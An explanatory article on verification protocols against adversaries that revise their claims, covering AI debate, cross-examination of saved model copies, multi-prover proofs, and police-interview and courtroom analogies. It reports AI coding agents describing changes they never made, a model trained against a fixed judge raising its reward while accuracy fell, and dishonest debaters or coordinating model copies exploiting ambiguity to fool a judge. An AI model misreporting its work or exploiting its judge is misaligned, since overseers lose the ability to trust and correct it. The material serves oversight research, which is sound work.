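# Verification protocols against adversaries who revise their claims after each challenge

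## What it means to check a party that adapts

A verification protocol is a set of rules by which a weak checker decides whether to believe a stronger party. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalized this idea in 1985 as the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted machine exchanges messages with a limited one to convince it that a statement is true, until the limited machine reaches a verdict. AI researchers have taken up the idea because AI systems now produce programs, research papers and long arguments that the people responsible for them cannot check in full. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. The checker's task is harder because the stronger party hears each objection and can change its claim, its argument or its whole approach before answering.

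### A code change under review

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from software engineering. One AI system, the coder, submits a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a shared program), and a second, the reviewer, checks it. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input, step by step, to show that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, and disputes the coder's account of what the library does. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the documented one. A human can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without reading the pull request.

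This goes well because the coder's statements keep their meaning from one message to the next. Suppose instead that their meaning can change, and that the coder writes in the pull request description that a new function "handles all dates". The reviewer produces a date that the function rejects, and the coder replies that "all dates" meant dates in the company's standard format. The reviewer then finds a date in that format that gives a wrong result, and the coder replies that "handles" only meant that the program would not crash. Each reply relies on a possible reading of the sentence, so after two correct objections the human has a longer transcript to read and no verdict.

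AI coding agents mostly describe their code changes correctly, but not always. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) as clear mismatches between description and code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The 1.7% is a rough figure, since the automatic score missed almost half of the mismatches in the sample that the researchers labeled themselves. They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched requests by hand, and the most common fault, at 45.4%, was a description of changes the agent had never made. A mismatch does not prove deceit, and the study did not look at how agents respond when a reviewer objects. Reviewers seem to go back and forth more with AI authors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis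 of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review at all.

### Provers, verifiers and what a protocol promises

The coder is the *prover*, the party that makes a claim and defends it. The human is the *verifier*, the weaker party that checks the claim, usually called the judge in work on debate. A *challenge* is any question, objection or test put to the prover during the check. Here the reviewing AI poses the challenges, but in many protocols the verifier does.

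Designers want two guarantees. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts an honest prover with a true claim with high probability. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Either one alone is worthless, because a verifier that accepts everything is complete and a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, attach a number to each. The designer picks two error levels, δ and γ, and requires that:

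- if the claim is false, then for every prover strategy, Pr[accept] ≤ δ;
- if the claim is true and the prover is honest, Pr[accept] ≥ 1 − γ.

The guarantee must hold "for every prover strategy", including strategies that adapt to the verifier's challenges. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before any conversation starts, the organizer lists all J requirements that a conflict-free schedule must meet. The organizer then draws one at random and checks it against the recorded times. If the schedule contains a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. Suppose the organizer draws the requirement for a speaker named Lee, who has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel that starts at 10:15. No explanation from the model can change the fact that these times overlap. The same bound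 does not automatically hold if the organizer chooses what to check based on the conversation, since the model's answers can then steer the organizer away from Lee.

An *adaptive adversary* is a dishonest party that chooses each move after seeing everything the checker has done so far. Zhang and colleagues write each answer as a function of all previous messages, including the latest challenge. A weaker adversary must choose all its answers before the first question. Soundness against the weaker adversary is little evidence of soundness in code review, where the coder reads every objection before replying.

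When a rival supplies the challenges, a soundness guarantee also has to specify how the rival should play. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that if the claim is false, the rival in their protocol wins with overwhelming probability by following one prescribed procedure, whatever strategy the prover uses. The earlier protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees only that each dishonest strategy has some reply that wins on average, and the right reply may depend on the strategy. This difference matters in practice when the prover keeps changing strategy, because someone has to find the new reply each time.

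### Three things a prover can revise

The coder who reinterprets "handles all dates" keeps the wording but changes its meaning, so each objection refutes a claim the coder no longer defends. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the statement and any records it refers to stay fixed during a review. Revising either starts a new review. An honest prover who discovers a mistake can still correct it, but the checks passed under the old claim no longer count. The rule works only if someone can tell when a revision has happened. That is easy with a schedule and a list of recorded times, but people may disagree about whether the meaning of an ordinary English sentence has changed. Zhang and colleagues restrict their model to statements with a definite truth value.

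A party can keep its claim but change the argument that supports it. The coder might defend a function with a trace and, once the trace breaks down, turn to a set of passing tests. The reviewer's work on the trace then no longer settles the claim. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) treats an agent that switches arguments as having admitted defeat. In the paper's example, two agents advise on a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob answers with Bali. Alice may attack Bali, for instance by saying that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob may reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. But Alice may not drop Alaska and propose Hawaii, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

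Irving and colleagues concede that this rule is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. They defend it for the end of training, when they assume both agents already use their best arguments. Before then, the rule reduces completeness, because a coder with correct code and a clumsy first explanation would lose, though most reviewers would rather hear the better explanation.

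A prover can be perfectly consistent within each review and still adapt its strategy between reviews. A model that goes through thousands of reviews during training drifts toward whatever got past the judge. A person who is allowed to resubmit a rejected change does the same, more slowly. Holding the prover to its claims within a single review doesn't prevent this, because those claims don't bind it in the next one.

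Irving and colleagues considered agents that remember past debates and concluded that memory does not change optimal play, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. This is correct, but optimal play against a judge with systematic errors may mean exploiting those errors, and a model learns what they are through repeated encounters with the judge.

### Debate, training against a judge, and red-teaming

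Most of the evidence about adaptive provers comes from three kinds of setup.

In a *debate*, two AI models see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making a limited number of short statements, then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They consider whether the claim holds in any particular setting to be an empirical question.

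*Reinforcement learning against a judge* is a way to train a model without an answer key. The model writes an answer, the judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge was a smaller language model that stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of favorable votes, so six favorable votes earned 0.75. Whether an answer is true affects this reward only through the judge's opinion. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way with no opponent to criticize its answers, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell.

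*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. The attackers may be people or other models. When the system is a verification protocol, the red team plays the dishonest prover. The results depend heavily on whether the attackers work from a prepared list of attacks (a static test) or may study the defense and adjust to it (an adaptive test).

### Four complexity classes

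Theorists describe the reach of a protocol by the hardest class of problems it can settle. They count a computation as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Four classes come up repeatedly:

- **P**: yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP**: problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
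- **PSPACE**: problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP**: problems where every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

Each class contains the ones above it. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates the gap between solving and checking with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the friendship data can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows a way to find one significantly faster than trying all the groups. Whether P and NP differ was still open in December 2026.

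Irving and colleagues compare complexity classes to ways of using a human judge, whom they model as a polynomial-time algorithm. A judge who answers questions unaided can solve problems in P. A judge who checks an answer supplied by one model can solve problems in NP. A judge who watches two models debate for a polynomial number of turns can solve problems in PSPACE, provided that both models play optimally. They present these results only as analogies. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

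### Two ways for a check to fail

A false claim can survive because nobody can find the flaw, or because the judge wrongly assesses the evidence presented. Suppose the coder's program fails only under some rare combination of conditions, and neither AI can work out which. The reviewer may be sure a bug exists but be unable to identify it, so even a perfect judge would not help. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Now suppose the reviewer has found the wrong library version and said so, but the coder's reply is fluent and the human believes it. More searching would not have helped, because the reviewer had already found the flaw. Judge hacking is when a model wins by exploiting such errors by the judge.

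Theorists have mostly studied hidden flaws because their models of human judgment leave little else to study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle that answers yes or no to a question in a single step. Its answers always count as correct, so the only issue left is whether the debate ever brings it the right question. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate made the same assumption.

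Experimenters have mostly studied the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics problems with known answers, kept those answers out of the training reward, and used them to measure how far the judge's verdicts drifted from the truth. Obfuscated arguments are an exception, since they were first observed in experiments with human debaters.

Zhang and colleagues cross the line from the other side, with a theorem that allows for human mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes the check as actually performed is then at most

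1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the chance that a false claim passes a single check is at most 0.55. A flawless checker would need seven passed checks in a row to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 1%, and the fallible one needs eight, so ordinary carelessness adds only one check. However, the theorem requires c to hold after every possible conversation, including the prover's latest answer. A prover that has trained on human reviewers will have looked for answers that confuse them. Zhang and colleagues used language models in both roles of their simulations, so they did not measure c for people. If some style of answer lowered c to 0.2, the bound for a single check would rise to 0.9, and a false claim could pass the same eight checks up to 43% of the time.

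## Fixing what a claim means before challenging it

In late 2019, a team at the AI company OpenAI ran debates between people, and dishonest debaters kept making the move that the coder made with "handles all dates". *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how two people who knew physics argued over a short, tricky problem before a judge who was not a physicist. One problem was whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by whatever means worked. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

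Free-form debates did not pin down what claims meant, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. In one debate, the honest side asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side stalled by asking what "varying" meant, then demanded an explanation of something else.

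The team responded to evasiveness with *structured debate*. In each round, both debaters write two to four short claims at the same time, then object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the final round, which should concern a single narrow claim.

Narrowing the dispute made vague wording more useful to a dishonest debater. A debater had 250 characters for an argument, too few to define unfamiliar terms, and each new round left out some of the earlier context. One debate concerned an iceberg that contained a large air bubble and floated in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but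 the tub would overflow only if the total displacement rose, and it doesn't. The debater could mean the ice alone when the opponent disputed the increase, then the ice and the air when the opponent disputed the overflow.

In general, the dishonest debater asserts X and says that X implies Y. One reading of X is true but does not imply Y, and another implies Y but is false. The judge can't rule against whoever is vague, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will be vague too. A clarifying question settles a single ambiguous word, but it doesn't help when defining all the terms would take more text than the judge can read, because some ambiguity always remains for the dishonest debater to use.

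### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues proposed *cross-examination*, which is meant for debaters that are AI models:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent puts a question of up to 200 characters to the copy. The copy has seen nothing after the statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument came under attack.
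3. The opponent may ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to use.
4. The opponent may quote the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater quotes.

An example with prime numbers illustrates this. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater claims there are five. It argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". Before choosing what to attack, the honest debater asks a copy to restate "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =.

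- If the copy includes 5, the range holds two primes, 5 and 7. But 5 was already among the first three, so the argument counts it twice. The honest debater attacks the addition.
- If the copy excludes 5, the range holds only one prime, 7. The honest debater attacks the count.

If a debater later switches readings, the opponent can quote the earlier answer. A copy might also refuse to choose a reading, and the honest debater can then quote the refusal if the other side goes on to rely on the phrase. Barnes and colleagues call this last part of their case hand-wavy, and they think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the method. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples but give no success rates, so the evidence from people is limited to the designers' impressions.

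### Attacking an inference, and stopping

The honest debater can defeat the first reading of "between 5 and 10" only if allowed to attack the addition. Both claims being added are true, so a debate that can only examine individual claims would never reach the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the problem of misleading implications. Their remedy, *meta-debate*, adds one more question to every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? The honest debater can choose to debate that question and explain why true claims don't support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano use "better" rather than "true" because the truth of some sentences is in doubt, as in their example, "The King of France is bald."

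Debaters also need a way to choose the next question. If a random draw picks who chooses, a dishonest debater can return to the same question at every turn and keep the debate from ever reaching a claim that the judge can understand. Barnes and Christiano address this with *recursion payments*. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next question, and if both will, a random draw decides between them. Looping therefore lowers a debater's score, but it remains unclear how much a judge should infer from an objection when neither debater would give up score to pursue it.

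### Why the copies must be kept apart

Cross-examination resembles an older construction from cryptography, the *multi-prover interactive proof* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988), in which two provers try to convince one verifier. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questions start they can't talk to each other or see each other's exchanges with the verifier. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* compares them to two suspects who have rehearsed an alibi and now sit in separate rooms. Interviewers who hold back evidence rely on a similar ignorance, since the suspect must answer without knowing what the answer will be checked against.

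Separating the provers is enough to create a commitment. Suppose the provers want to fix a bit m, either 0 or 1, and reveal it later. They agree in advance on a random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. The verifier tosses a coin and shows the result only to the first prover. On heads the first prover sends m + r, and on tails m − r, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Since r is random, the verifier learns nothing about m from this number. To reveal the bit, the second prover states r and the verifier solves for m.

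Suppose the second prover wants to turn a 0 into a 1. It must state r − 1 if the coin landed heads and r + 1 if it landed tails, but it has not seen the coin, so it fails at least half the time. Repeating the protocol n times cuts its chance of success to 1 in 2ⁿ. If the first prover could tell the second the result of the toss, the second could change the bit at will.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) showed in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a polynomial-time verifier can check exactly the problems in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, a result usually written MIP = NEXP. With one prover, the verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a single prover can fit each answer to the questions it has already heard, while a table of answers written in advance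 cannot change.

The verifier can use the second prover to hold the first to a fixed table of answers. It asks the first prover all its questions, then picks one at random and asks the second prover that question alone. The second prover therefore has one answer for each question it might receive, and these answers form the table. If the first prover's answers all match the table, it has gained nothing by adapting. If even one of 100 answers differs, the verifier catches the mismatch with probability at least 1/100. Over 1,000 such rounds, the chance of escaping every time is at most about 0.004%. This bound holds even if the provers confer between rounds, as long as they can't communicate during one.

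### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by trying every possible transcript and reusing the same memory. Barnes and colleagues connect this limit to ambiguity through the example of a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose intermediate states are too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and describes a few earlier states vaguely. The honest debater tries to find which half of the computation contains the error, but after a couple of moves, the states at the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Huge numbers of readings of the middle state fit the beginning, and huge numbers fit the end. Although no reading fits both, the honest debater can't show with a feasible number of questions which half is wrong.

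Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the dishonest debater, taken from the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state. The copy doesn't know which stretch is in dispute. If copies tend to give the same answers, those answers define a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. Since the final state is false, the record contains a wrong step. The honest debater halves the disputed stretch n times to reach that step, and the judge checks the few bits involved. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits at the last moment, the honest debater asks fresh copies for it until one gives the original value, then quotes the contradiction.

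The same method works on the exponentially long proofs that define NEXP, with the copies supplying the proof one entry at a time. Babai and colleagues recount an earlier result with nearly the same structure, in which Peterson and Reif described NEXP as a game where two players who cannot communicate with each other face one opponent who talks to both.

A multi-prover proof relies on the verifier to find the error, while cross-examination relies on a competing prover. Babai and colleagues' verifier translates the problem into algebra, which requires a mathematically precise claim, and then finds the error with random questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail once a computation may consult a black box, such as a human's judgment. They recover efficient checking by making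 the provers compete. In one of their protocols, the first debater writes out a whole computation, the second names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The human answers a constant number of questions, however long the computation is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses cross-examination to bound how much of a debate the judge must read. For a yes-or-no function computed by a circuit, the number of bits the judge must read grows at most with the logarithm of the circuit's size, so squaring the size only doubles the bound.

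Reaching NEXP is a weaker result than it sounds because it assumes optimal debaters. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) defines a method as reaching a class if the judge has a feasible strategy under which an *optimal* model answers every problem in the class correctly. Optimal debaters here can search exponentially large objects for errors. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only up to MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that may use randomness. The obstacle was obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination can fix what such an argument means, but the honest debater still has to find the flaw.

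### Substitutes for people, who cannot be copied

Copying is simple with a language model, though human debaters needed a different method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running the same model again without the debate's earlier messages in its input. Beth Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that saved copies were one of the things that made debate look more promising to her.

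One substitute is *backtracking*. When a debater gives an answer that the opponent did not expect, the two return to the round in which the disputed term first appeared. The debater confirms what the term means, and they replay the debate from there, where the opponent can make different moves. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side could predict the other's answers, which has the same effect as if each had committed to its answers. But a losing debater could backtrack forever, so the method depends on good faith. Barnes and colleagues accept this for experiments with people because they intend the real mechanism for machines.

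*Team debate* relies less on goodwill. A teammate leaves the room and later sees the debate only up to the disputed statement, including any notes the speaker left. In the simpler version, the teammate answers the opponent's question, which gives speakers a reason to write down what they mean as they go. In a more complex version, the speaker and the absent teammate both answer, and the challenger's own teammate guesses which answer came from the absent one. A correct guess wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge something, whether or not the other side has changed its meaning.

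Neither substitute helps if the original problem is ambiguous, so Barnes and Christiano added a *question-definer*, who rules on what the problem means without seeing the debate or the answer. The question-definer knows no more physics than the judge.

### Copies that coordinate and honest speakers who slip

Copies of one model share the same training, so they may well give the same false account without communicating. This does no harm by itself, because a consistent false account is a commitment that the opponent can search for the error. The danger is that a copy gets information about what has happened since the statement was made. Babai and colleagues note that even the timing of a message could carry information, and they rule this out by definition or by fixing the schedule in advance. The wording of a question can also reveal the attack. For example, a copy asked "Does the iceberg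 still include the air that escaped?" can guess which part of the argument is being challenged. The method would fail entirely if the copies shared a memory that survived the removal of earlier messages.

Training may cause a different problem, because the honest debater needs to predict the dishonest one's answers, while the dishonest one benefits from being unpredictable. But the dishonest debater's own copies must also predict its answers, or they will contradict one another. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. Without a secret signal, teammates can only coordinate on a move that their opponents can also predict and beat. The researchers believe that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change,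 and that training on it could be unstable. The UK AI Security Institute still counts debate with cross-examination among the protocols that fall short in some way. Its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as an open problem whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help bring cross-examination into newer forms of debate.

Honest debaters can also contradict themselves. If an honest model misstates its meaning in 5% of its answers, independently each time, an opponent who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and the rules let the opponent show the judge only that one. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one side never lies or misleads, so a single damaging quotation can make an honest debater lose. The cherry-picking that exposes a shifting liar thus reduces completeness when an honest debater is unreliable. Showing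 the judge a count of all ten answers would help distinguish an occasional slip (nine against one) from the lack of a settled meaning (five against five).

A count would not help when the question itself is bad. A second reader agreed that blind guessing was a fatal flaw in team debate and proposed asking both teammates a yes-or-no question instead, with the team losing the debate if their answers differed. But the reader also saw that an opponent could ask something so obscure and off-topic that two honest people would often answer it differently.

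## Holding back evidence until the other side has committed: interviews and courts

Police can keep a suspect from learning what evidence they have, but they often reveal it in the first few minutes of an interview. *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) describes American interrogations that typically opened with the evidence, as some police manuals recommend. A guilty suspect then knows what his story has to explain. If the police mention his footprints at the scene, he won't claim that he has never been there. Once his story fits the evidence, the interviewer can judge only his demeanor, which is a poor guide to whether he is lying. Hartwig let 30 criminal investigators, with an average of 21.7 years of police experience, question mock suspects however they liked. They told liars from truth-tellers 56.7% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

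### Account first, evidence last

Pär Anders Granhag, Maria Hartwig and colleagues developed the *strategic use of evidence* technique, which reverses this order. Suppose a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene of a crime.

1. The interviewer asks for a free account of the day and mentions no evidence.
2. The interviewer asks about the facts behind the evidence without revealing it. Does the suspect own a car? What does it look like? Did the suspect use it that day, and where did it go? A question about who else had the keys would close off another innocent explanation.
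3. Only then does the interviewer mention the witness.

Without the second step, a suspect who hears about the witness can say that a brother had borrowed the car. The second step makes that explanation contradict an answer the suspect has already given.

*Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions* explains that the technique assumes guilty and innocent people try to appear innocent in different ways. Guilty suspects leave incriminating details out of their free account and tend to deny them when asked. Innocent suspects mostly tell what happened, because they expect the truth to clear them. Many of those Hartwig interviewed said something like "I was innocent and it was showing."

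### The police-trainee experiment

Hartwig's main test, published as a journal article in 2006, used 82 police trainees and 82 mock suspects. It followed much the same procedure as an earlier experiment, in which guilty students stole money from a briefcase in a store and innocent students ran an errand there that required touching the briefcase. The witness statements and fingerprints therefore applied to both groups and could not show who was guilty, though what the suspects said about that evidence might.

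Half the trainees took a three-hour course. They learned to pick out the incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions about them and disclose them only at the end, and they practiced on each other. The course did not cover how liars look or sound. The other half received the same kind of case file and questioned suspects in their own way.

The trained group judged 85.4% of suspects correctly (35 of 41), and the untrained group 56.1% (23 of 41). Trained interviewers believed 14.3% of the liars, compared with 45% for untrained interviewers, and disbelieved 15% of the truth-tellers, compared with 42.9%. Training therefore improved both soundness and completeness, which greater suspicion alone would not have done. But the trained group had only 41 interviews, so the result is consistent with a true accuracy of about 72% to 93%. The suspects were students, the crime was simple, and Hartwig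 did not check whether the skill lasted.

Late disclosure alone achieves much less. In the earlier experiment, scripted interviews differed only in when the interviewer disclosed the evidence, and other students judged the recordings. Those who saw late disclosure were right just over 60% of the time, against just over 42% for early disclosure. Even with late disclosure, they did little better than chance on truthful suspects. Hartwig suggests that they treated a contradiction with the evidence as a sign of lying but did not treat agreement as a sign of honesty. The trained interviewers may have used both signs.

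### What later studies confirm

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did, by 1.38 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would contradict the evidence more than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 84% of the time. The gap was larger when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually.

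Liars repeat a story about as consistently as honest people do. When the same analysis compared people's repeated statements with each other, the gap between the two groups was only 0.05 standard deviations, or 51% by the same calculation. Copies of a debater can likewise agree on a false account. The liars in these studies could be detected because they contradicted something outside their own story.

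The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) also found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more after late or gradual disclosure than after early disclosure. However, it found signs of small-study effects, in which smaller experiments report larger effects, often because small studies with weak results go unpublished.

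### Suspects who change tactics

A suspect who knows the technique could admit every harmless detail. *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015) tested this by telling some mock suspects which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Guilty suspects who got the warning planned differently and became somewhat more forthcoming, but they were still less forthcoming overall than innocent suspects. This was a mild test of adaptation because the suspects received a description of the technique but had no chance to practice against it.

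Other researchers try to make use of the suspect's adaptation. Guilty suspects hold back less when they think the interviewer already knows a lot. In the *shift-of-strategy* approach, the interviewer points out conflicts between the suspect's account and the evidence during the interview, without making accusations, so that the suspect comes to see withholding as a losing strategy. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (Luke and Granhag, 2023) tested this on 300 mock suspects. Interviewers challenged every discrepancy immediately in one version and only severe ones in another, while a control group was asked direct questions and shown no evidence. Challenging every discrepancy drew out more new information than direct questioning did, and it led suspects to change strategy partway through.

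That was the approach's only laboratory test until Lina Nyström's doctoral thesis, *Changing the Game* (2025). Her five experiments covered more than 800 interviews, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information*. Guilty participants again tended to become more forthcoming, and those who disclosed more felt they had appeared more innocent. In the one study that included innocent participants, they said the same amount whether or not the interviewer showed evidence.

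These experiments measured how much true information suspects gave, not whether interviewers could tell who was lying. The two aims conflict somewhat, because revealing a piece of evidence helps persuade the suspect to talk, but the interviewer can no longer use it to catch a false denial.

### Rules that bind parties to their words

Courts cannot rely on surprise in the same way. European Union law requires police to tell suspects what they are accused of and gives the defense access to the case materials by the time the case goes to court. In American civil cases, both sides reveal most of their evidence before trial. A party that has seen the other side's evidence can fit a story to it, so the law limits how far parties can depart from what they have already said.

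Courts impose the most explicit commitment requirement on expert witnesses. Under the US federal rules, an expert hired for a civil case must give the other side a signed report containing every opinion the expert will offer and the reasons for it. The default deadline is 90 days before trial, and the opponent's expert then has 30 days to respond. This gives the opponent time to test the expert's calculations, which it could not do if it first heard the theory in court. A judge will normally exclude an opinion that was missing from the report, unless the omission was justified or harmless. Experts who find a mistake must correct their reports, but a judge may treat a late correction as a new opinion and exclude it. A party whose conclusion is true but whose first argument was faulty can therefore be prevented from presenting its only good argument.

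Ordinary witnesses may change their accounts, but a lawyer can then confront them with an earlier statement that conflicts with their testimony. Lawyers call this *impeachment by prior inconsistent statement*. The jury hears both versions, and the witness normally gets a chance to explain. The rule discourages witnesses from adjusting their testimony to suit the case, but it also penalizes people with ordinary memories. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, points out that remembering and retelling produce some inconsistencies without any intent to deceive. In the pooled studies, liars were as consistent between statements as truth-tellers, so a juror who treats every changed detail as a lie would reject honest witnesses about as often as dishonest ones.

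*Judicial estoppel* goes further and can prevent a party from reversing its position at all. In the leading American case, *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the two states had agreed in the 1970s that "middle of the river" in a 1740 boundary decree meant the middle of the main navigation channel. New Hampshire later claimed that the boundary ran along the Maine shore. The Supreme Court refused to consider the new claim. It asked whether the two positions clearly conflicted, whether a court had accepted the first one, and whether the change would give New Hampshire an unfair advantage.

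Judicial estoppel is meant to keep parties from playing courts off against each other, even if the new position is correct. In New Hampshire v. Maine, the justices left room for a party whose first position was an honest mistake, but they found that New Hampshire had had every opportunity to research the boundary the first time. A party that was honest but careless may therefore be held to its mistaken position.

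### How the order of speaking matters

Courts also decide who speaks when. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, use a small mathematical model to work out how much this matters. A listener must choose between two sides. Each of five independent facts favors one side, and the right choice is the side that at least three facts favor. Both debaters know all five facts, while the listener knows none and has time for only two arguments. Each argument reveals one fact that favors the speaker. Debaters cannot lie, but they can omit facts that hurt them.

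The five facts have 32 possible combinations. The listener announces in advance which exchanges win, and the best rule is the one under which the wrong side wins in the fewest combinations.

- **One speaker.** If any two favorable facts are enough to win, the speaker wrongly wins all ten cases with exactly two. A better rule requires both facts to come from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5}. A speaker with three favorable facts can always manage this, while a speaker with only two can do so in just four cases. This rule makes **four** mistakes.
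- **Both at once.** Each debater gives one argument without hearing the other's. The best rule makes **five** mistakes.
- **One after the other.** The second debater hears the first argument and then answers it. The best rule makes **three** mistakes.

The rule that achieves three mistakes specifies which answers count:

| First debater argues | Second debater wins only by answering with |
|---|---|
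| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

All five facts carry equal weight, yet fact 2 defeats fact 1 and fact 3 does not, because the choice of answer reveals information about the other facts. Suppose the first debater argues fact 1 and the second answers with fact 3. The second debater would have used fact 2 if possible, so fact 2 must favor the first side. That side now has two facts to one, with two unknown, and a 75% chance of being right.

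If the answer is fact 2, the chance drops to 20%. The first debater would have opened with an argument that had no winning answer if one had been available, so this answer rules out three of the eight ways facts 3, 4 and 5 could turn out. Only one of the remaining five gives the first side a majority.

Fact 1 is not a winning answer to fact 3 either, so whichever of the two comes second loses. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule for two arguments has some pair like this. People seem to share the intuition. They asked 58 students to counter a Tuesday report that one television channel was better, using either Wednesday's or Thursday's report, both of which favored the other channel. About 69% chose Wednesday, although both days mattered equally. Answering with Thursday suggests that Wednesday's report agreed with Tuesday's.

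The model assumes that both debaters already play as well as possible, so practice cannot raise the number of mistakes, but choosing which disputes to bring can. A first debater who wants to win with a false claim could bring only cases where facts 1 and 2 are favorable and the other three are not, and win every time. Renumbering the facts at random before each debate would reduce the success rate of any claim with two favorable facts to one in five.

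The assumption that nobody lies is harder to drop. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a debate that partly relaxes it and always reaches the right outcome. The first debater names three supposedly favorable facts without proving any of them, and the second wins by proving that one is unfavorable. If the first debater's claim is false, at least one of the three must be unfavorable. The listener sees proof of only one fact, but the list must stay fixed and the second debater must know where it is wrong.

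### A party that can rehearse

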